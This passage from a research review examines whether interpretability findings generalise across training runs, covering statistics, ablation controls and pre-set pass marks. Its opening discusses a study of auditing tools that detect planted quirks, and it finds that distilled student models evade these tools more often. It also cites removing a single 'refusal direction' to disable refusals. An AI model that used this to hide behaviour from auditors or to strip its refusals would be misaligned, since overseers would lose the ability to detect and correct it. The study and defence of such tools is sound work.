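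Integrated training produced the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering with every quirk and both base models. The logit lens was an exception on the Italian food quirk. The cake facts were generally hard to find, and many logit-lens scores were no better than noise. The training methods otherwise had no consistent ranking. Mixing in unrelated data, which should make a quirk harder to find, lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

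The researchers also used the altered models as "teachers", training a model from the other family on their answers. The students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers, but activation oracles identified it much less often:

| Models | Average oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained variants | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
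| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on preferences | 5.6% |

These results suggest why the common recipes make the test too easy. A final round of training on one narrow subject can leave a trace in the model's activations, even on unrelated text, and a tool that compares the model with its original version can detect it. A student model trained on its teacher's ordinary answers may acquire the quirk without the traces of the artificial training data. Real unwanted behaviour may also arise gradually from mixed data, and investigators often have no clean version of the model for comparison.

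Changing the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the gaps between methods aren't just noise. But the study tested this only with the cake facts, where most scores were low anyway. The study does show that success on one recipe is weak evidence of success on another. Because the quirks were harmless and the models small, it doesn't show how well the tools would detect deception in a much larger model.

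### One model or many?

Biderman and colleagues write that most circuit analysis is done on a single model, often at a single checkpoint, though they don't count the studies. Whether that is a problem depends partly on the research's purpose.

Someone who monitors a deployed model needs to know what that model does. Its weights are fixed, millions of people may use the same copy, and researchers can experiment on it directly. Findings from other models could mislead someone monitoring this one, since even the ten Pythia runs don't all deliver the answer through the same number of heads. Biderman and colleagues also describe a pragmatic view in AI safety that reducing harm now can't wait for a general theory.

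In each of five instruction-tuned models, He and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream whose removal cut refusals of harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. A developer who wants to protect or monitor refusals in one of these models can use the result for that model whether or not the other four behave the same way.

One reason to study many models is that developers replace them often. An explanation that took months to build may soon be obsolete unless some of it applies to the successor. Researchers also tend to word their conclusions as claims about language models in general, which need evidence from more than one model. Biderman and colleagues add that a description such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" may reflect only an accident of one training run. They want theories that predict which mechanisms training will produce, so that developers can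 prevent problems instead of patching finished models.

The two sides often defend different claims, so they disagree less than it seems. Testing a claim about one model requires varied prompts, as the failures with kisses and repeated names show, but not a second model. Testing a claim about language models in general requires both varied prompts and more than one model.

Even so, monitoring one model depends on some knowledge of others. He and colleagues knew to look for a single refusal direction because earlier researchers had reported one. And if a tool finds no hidden behaviour in a deployed model, its users need to know how often it misses such behaviour. They can't measure that on the deployed model, because nobody knows whether it has hidden behaviour, so they have to use models with planted behaviour and assume that the result carries over. Szablewski and colleagues' results call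 that assumption into question.

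## How to test whether a finding generalises

Researchers have proposed many separate checks on whether a mechanistic finding generalises. Together they form a procedure with seven steps:

1. State the claim and its reference class, the population of models it is about.
2. Decide in what respects the models must agree.
3. Sample training runs from that population.
4. Measure how much the method's results vary on a single model.
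5. Match components between models.
6. Test the components' causal role in each model.
7. Report every run, including the failures.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable.

### The claim and its reference class

The claim "Pythia-160M has previous-token heads" could be about one set of trained weights, every model the same training recipe would produce, or transformers in general. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) calls the single model an artifact and the recipe a procedure, and points out that an experiment on one artifact doesn't establish much about the procedure.

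Trott chose a narrow reference class, Pythia models of different sizes and seeds trained on the same data, reasoning that if generalisation is possible anywhere, it should be possible there. Wider classes are hard to sample. Developers build models for their own research or commercial purposes, so existing models are not representative of all the models that could be built.

The reference class also determines which differences count as noise. Biderman and colleagues note that studying a phenomenon across seeds means treating the differences between seeds as something to average away. That would be a mistake for models trained to turn statements into questions, because the seed can affect which rule the model learns. Biderman and colleagues add that many claims about "language models" come from models trained mostly on English, so a claim should name the language too.

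The second step is to choose among the axes of correspondence, such as function, position and timing. The resulting claim may have to be modest. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) applied the same procedure to GPT-2 Small and the smaller DistilGPT2 and found important heads in both, but at different indices. The paper concludes only that the procedure works on both models, not that the same head recurs. Even that conclusion is weak evidence of generality, because DistilGPT2's developers trained it to imitate GPT-2.

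### Why the training run is the unit of evidence

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) plots the strength of eight heads in each of five training runs, which gives 40 points. The sample size for a claim about what a sixth run would contain is much closer to five, because heads in one run share their initial weights and data order and affect one another during training. If one head learns to copy names, training puts less pressure on the others to do the same.

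Statisticians call it pseudoreplication when researchers count such observations as independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises counting units at the level where the experiment draws new random conditions. For a claim about training, that level is the training run.

A standard formula shows how much difference this makes. With n runs, m heads in each and a correlation ρ between heads in the same run, the average over all the heads is about as precise as an average over this many independent heads:

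effective sample size = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Five runs of eight heads give an effective sample size of 40 if ρ, the correlation between heads in the same run, is 0, about 9 if ρ is 0.5, and 5 if ρ is 1. If the heads are strongly correlated, adding more heads per run cannot make up for having few runs. The same is true of prompts and checkpoints. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) handles this correctly by calculating its confidence intervals over seeds, although it makes many interventions in each network.

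### How many runs are enough

Suppose a fraction p of all the runs in the reference class would contain a circuit. The probability that n independent runs all contain it is pⁿ. If all n do, the one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which this result would have had only a 5% chance:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all with the circuit | Lower bound on its frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
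| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 25 | 89% |
| 59 | 95% |

In a small sample, a single failure lowers the bound a great deal. If nine runs out of ten have the circuit instead of all ten, the bound falls from 74% to 61%. Small samples can also miss common exceptions. Two of the ten Pythia runs with 410 million parameters went wrong. If that is the true rate, three new runs would all be normal about half the time.

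The run in which researchers discovered a circuit should not count as a test of their claim, because they chose the claim to fit that run. Rivière and Trott, for example, found their disambiguation heads in the original Pythia-14M, so only the nine other seeds are tests. The timing of the largest change in the heads' attention matched in all nine, which gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 72% on the share of seeds that would show that timing.

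These figures assume that the method never misses a circuit. If it detects a real one only 90% of the time, the chance of detecting it in all of ten runs that contain it is only 35%. The figures also apply only to the kind of runs sampled. Testing 59 seeds of one training recipe doesn't show whether the finding holds at a different batch size. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) warns against comparing models' performance by varying only the seed. More than half of the 85 language-processing papers it examined used seeds in some risky way.

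### Combining runs and test items

The bound above treats a circuit as present or absent. Many results are instead averages, such as the accuracy a model loses when researchers ablate a set of heads, and these depend on the choice of prompts as well as the runs. Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both. They trained BERT 25 times, changing the initial weights and data order together, and used these steps:

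1. Draw 25 runs at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw a set of test items in the same way, and use it for every run.
3. Average the score over these runs and items.
4. Repeat many times, for example 1,000. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty of the original one.

To compare two treatments applied to the same pretrained models, researchers draw the same runs for both, which removes much of the variation between seeds. If the two groups of models are unrelated, researchers draw runs for each group separately. The p-value is the share of draws in which the difference has the wrong sign.

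In the worked example, Sellam and colleagues measured how closely a model's gender associations for 60 occupations followed employment statistics. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 between seeds, so a single model could have given almost any answer. Further training on text with swapped pronouns lowered the average from 0.42 to 0.26, with a p-value of 0.001. Training from scratch on such text seemed to lower it further, to 0.19. For this second, unpaired comparison, the p-value depended on what they resampled:

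| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who accounted only for the runs would have reported a clear improvement, although the evidence was weak.

The same method would work for circuits, with prompts as the test items and the effect of an ablation as the score. But the supporting theorem requires many runs and many items. Sampling three runs with replacement gives only ten different selections, and one draw in nine consists of the same run three times. The proof also covers only scores that are averages over test items. Sellam and colleagues conjecture that the method works more widely, and their own gender example depends on that conjecture because its score is a correlation, which isn't such an average.

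If ablation has a large effect in half the runs and none in the rest, the average effect describes neither group, so researchers should publish the result for each run as well as the average.

### Noise, matching and controls

Before comparing models, researchers need to know how much the method disagrees with itself. Barez and colleagues propose repeating an analysis K times with different seeds for the method and averaging the agreement between every pair of results:

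stability = 1/(K(K − 1)) · Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ), over all i ≠ j

Fᵢ is the set of features or the circuit found in the i-th repeat, and Align is any measure of overlap, such as the Jaccard index. The paper also recommends rephrasing the prompts and making small changes to the settings.

Fixing the method's seed doesn't remove all of this noise. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), running the same code with the same seed on a different graphics processor changed some detection scores by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Méloux and colleagues warn that relying on a single unstable result could give people unjustified confidence that a model is safe.

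The next step is to match components between models by their attention patterns or activity, or by first aligning their representations with a method such as Procrustes. Researchers should choose the matches on one set of prompts and test them on another, because the best match among many candidates will look good partly by chance.

Each model then needs its own causal test. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, gives one with two useful controls. Xu ablates the candidate heads, then the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, then every head in those layers. Ablating the candidates should do much more damage than ablating the random heads, and nearly as much as ablating every head in those layers.

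Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model from six seeds on stories in which it had to recall a code word. In one run, ablating four candidate heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating four others in that layer made no difference. In a second run, the candidate heads were in the last two layers, and ablating them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. Ablating the heads in the same positions in the first run had almost no effect.

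In the reverse test, ablating the four heads in the second run with the same numbers as the first run's heads cut accuracy to 25%. Xu concludes that both runs use these heads, which would be surprising because head numbers are arbitrary. If the second run also relied on exactly four of the 16 heads in its first layer, the chance of their having the same numbers would be 1 in 1,820. The random heads used for comparison came from the last two layers, so the result could instead reflect general damage to the first layer. Ablating four other first-layer heads in the second run would help to distinguish these explanations.

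Small details of an ablation can matter just as much. Each layer concatenates its heads' outputs, then mixes them with a matrix. Zeroing one head's section before the mixing removes that head's output, but zeroing the same section afterwards removes part of every head's output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* found a correlation of only 0.06 between the effects of these two methods across all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, so two teams using different methods could disagree about identical models.

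Finally, a report should include the runs in which the circuit was missing, the prompts it failed to explain, and any runs the researchers excluded, with the reasons. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tested an automated evaluator that re-runs the experiments behind interpretability reports. The most common inconsistency it found was a missing test of statistical significance. In one report, ablating the proposed circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components, which contradicted the report's conclusion.

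### Pass marks set in advance

Two models can resemble each other in many ways, and a researcher who looks at enough of them will find one that supports the claim. McCann tried to prevent this by setting four pass marks before analysing the bracket models. The explanation under test was a labelled copy of one trained model. McCann compared it first with that model and then with four others, after aligning their weights:

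| Test | Pass mark | Same model | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in outputs (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.00002 to 0.00019 |
| Largest difference in weights (mean squared) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured patching effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| The same for ablation effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

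Three of the four tests on the same model could hardly fail. In one, the weights matched because the explanation was a copy of them. For the last two, McCann had planned to predict each effect from a simple gradient, but across five seeds these predictions correlated with the measured effects at only −0.63 to 0.59. McCann replaced them with integrated gradients, which are mathematically guaranteed to equal the measured effects, apart from rounding. McCann acknowledges that passing these tests shows only that the calculations are consistent.

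The explanation narrowly failed the output test, which was a real test. Three of the four other runs passed. The last two tests in the comparisons between runs were the same measurement, so they count as one failure.

Researchers therefore have to fix the method of prediction in advance as well as the threshold, and the test must be one that a wrong explanation can fail. McCann checked this for the output test by damaging the part of the model that gives the nesting depth of brackets, which increased the difference almost a thousandfold. The weight test, however, can fail for reasons that don't matter. Two heads in the bracket model had almost no effect on its behaviour, but their weights still counted. A claim that two runs share a working circuit should not depend on the weights of heads that neither run uses.

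### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

A good explanation should also predict what a model will do in new situations. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge sequences of brackets. Every training sequence satisfied both of two rules or neither. The first rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the second also requires the brackets to nest properly. A sequence such as "())(" separates the rules because it satisfies only the first.

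The researchers used 18 combinations of depth, number of heads and weight decay. For each, they trained 15 models, pairing each of five sets of initial weights with each of three data orders. This design separates the effects of initial weights and data order, which most multi-seed studies change together. The two mattered about equally. Changing either one alone often shifted accuracy on the new sequences by at least 10 percentage points, and in extreme cases by more than 90. So data order alone can determine which rule a small network follows, even when its accuracy on familiar data is nearly perfect.

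Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a model would follow on new sequences from its attention on familiar ones. Some attention heads distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new sequences, and 68% of all the models that followed the rule had such a head. The 96% should be compared with the share of all 180 models that followed the rule, because predicting the rule for every model would be right that often. But the attention patterns added information beyond the training settings, which suggests that they did help predict the rule. In a similar test on 79 question-forming models, 76% of the models predicted to follow the English rule did so, and the test identified 85% of all the models that followed it.

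Some of these heads worked against the rule they predicted. When the researchers made attention uniform, models with one type of head followed the nesting rule less well, while models with another type followed it better. A head can be a reliable sign that a model follows a rule without helping the model follow it. Such a sign is enough to forecast behaviour, but removing the second type of head to suppress the rule would strengthen it.

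The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on new ones. Finding that an ablation has no effect on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that the component is unimportant.

### Confirming a mechanism through training

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers can be confident that a mechanism is linked to a behaviour when the link holds throughout training and in several settings. They cite induction heads as the main success and class-selective neurons, a remnant of early training, as a cautionary example.

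Some researchers propose three increasingly demanding signs of progress: predicting a property before training ends, changing it during training, and eventually designing a training procedure that produces it. They add that none of these proves understanding, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict a property without explaining it.

Researchers working with Pythia predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods did. Biderman and colleagues cite this retesting as an example of good scientific practice. Retesting is good practice if there was an independent reason to distrust the first method. Otherwise, researchers could keep refining their methods until the results matched their prediction, so they should also say in advance what result would refute it.

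### When retraining costs too much

Li and colleagues trained their bracket models in about 25 GPU-hours. One MultiBERTs run took about 1,728 hours on Google's TPU chips, so 59 runs would take about 102,000 hours, even though the model is tiny by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost. They mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but its developers have not released the checkpoints.

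Analysis is becoming easier to automate. *Mechanist* (2026) tested AI agents on reproducing 16 recent interpretability papers. Retraining still requires the computing power, however, and nobody can repeatedly retrain a frontier model just to check a circuit. The available substitutes each leave something untested:

| Substitute | What it varies | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Small models with many seeds | Initial weights and data order | Whether the result holds in large models |
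| Checkpoints of one run | Amount of training | Whether another run would differ |
| Retraining part of a model | Some of the weights | The influence of the part that stays fixed |
| Other model families | Almost everything at once | Which difference matters, and how much each recipe varies |

Small models trained with many seeds are the best source for estimating how often a circuit appears, but extrapolating from them to larger ones is risky. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted their five-state model of training to smaller Pythia models and used it to label the checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter runs. The versions fitted at 31, 70 and 160 million parameters gave labels that explained at least 96% of the variation in final accuracy, while the one fitted at 14 million explained only 18%. Even the high figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers fitted the final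 regression to the same ten 410-million-parameter runs, two of which were extreme.

Checkpoints from a training run can show whether a circuit persists as training continues. Xu followed a GPT-2-sized model after its training text changed from one collection of web pages to another, and the same five induction heads remained. However, the two collections were similar and the second phase was short. Checkpoints from a single run also can't show whether the same circuit would form in another run.

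Retraining part of a model takes less compute than starting again if the new training is short, but it can understate how much independently trained models differ. Some of McCann's bracket models used fixed copies of the first model's input and output weights. The largest remaining difference in weights was about 0.5, compared with 7 to 9 for models trained independently.

Agreement between model families is strong evidence that a finding doesn't depend on one training recipe. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the families differ in data, architecture and optimiser as well as seed. With only one model from each family, researchers can't tell whether a difference comes from the recipe or from normal variation between runs.

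When only one large model is available, Sellam and colleagues suggest checking where it falls in the distribution of repeated training runs. They did this with the original BERT, which scored higher than all 25 of their models on one benchmark and lower than all of them on another. Chance or small differences in training may explain this. The comparison would be even weaker for a frontier model, because the repeated runs would also have to use much smaller models.
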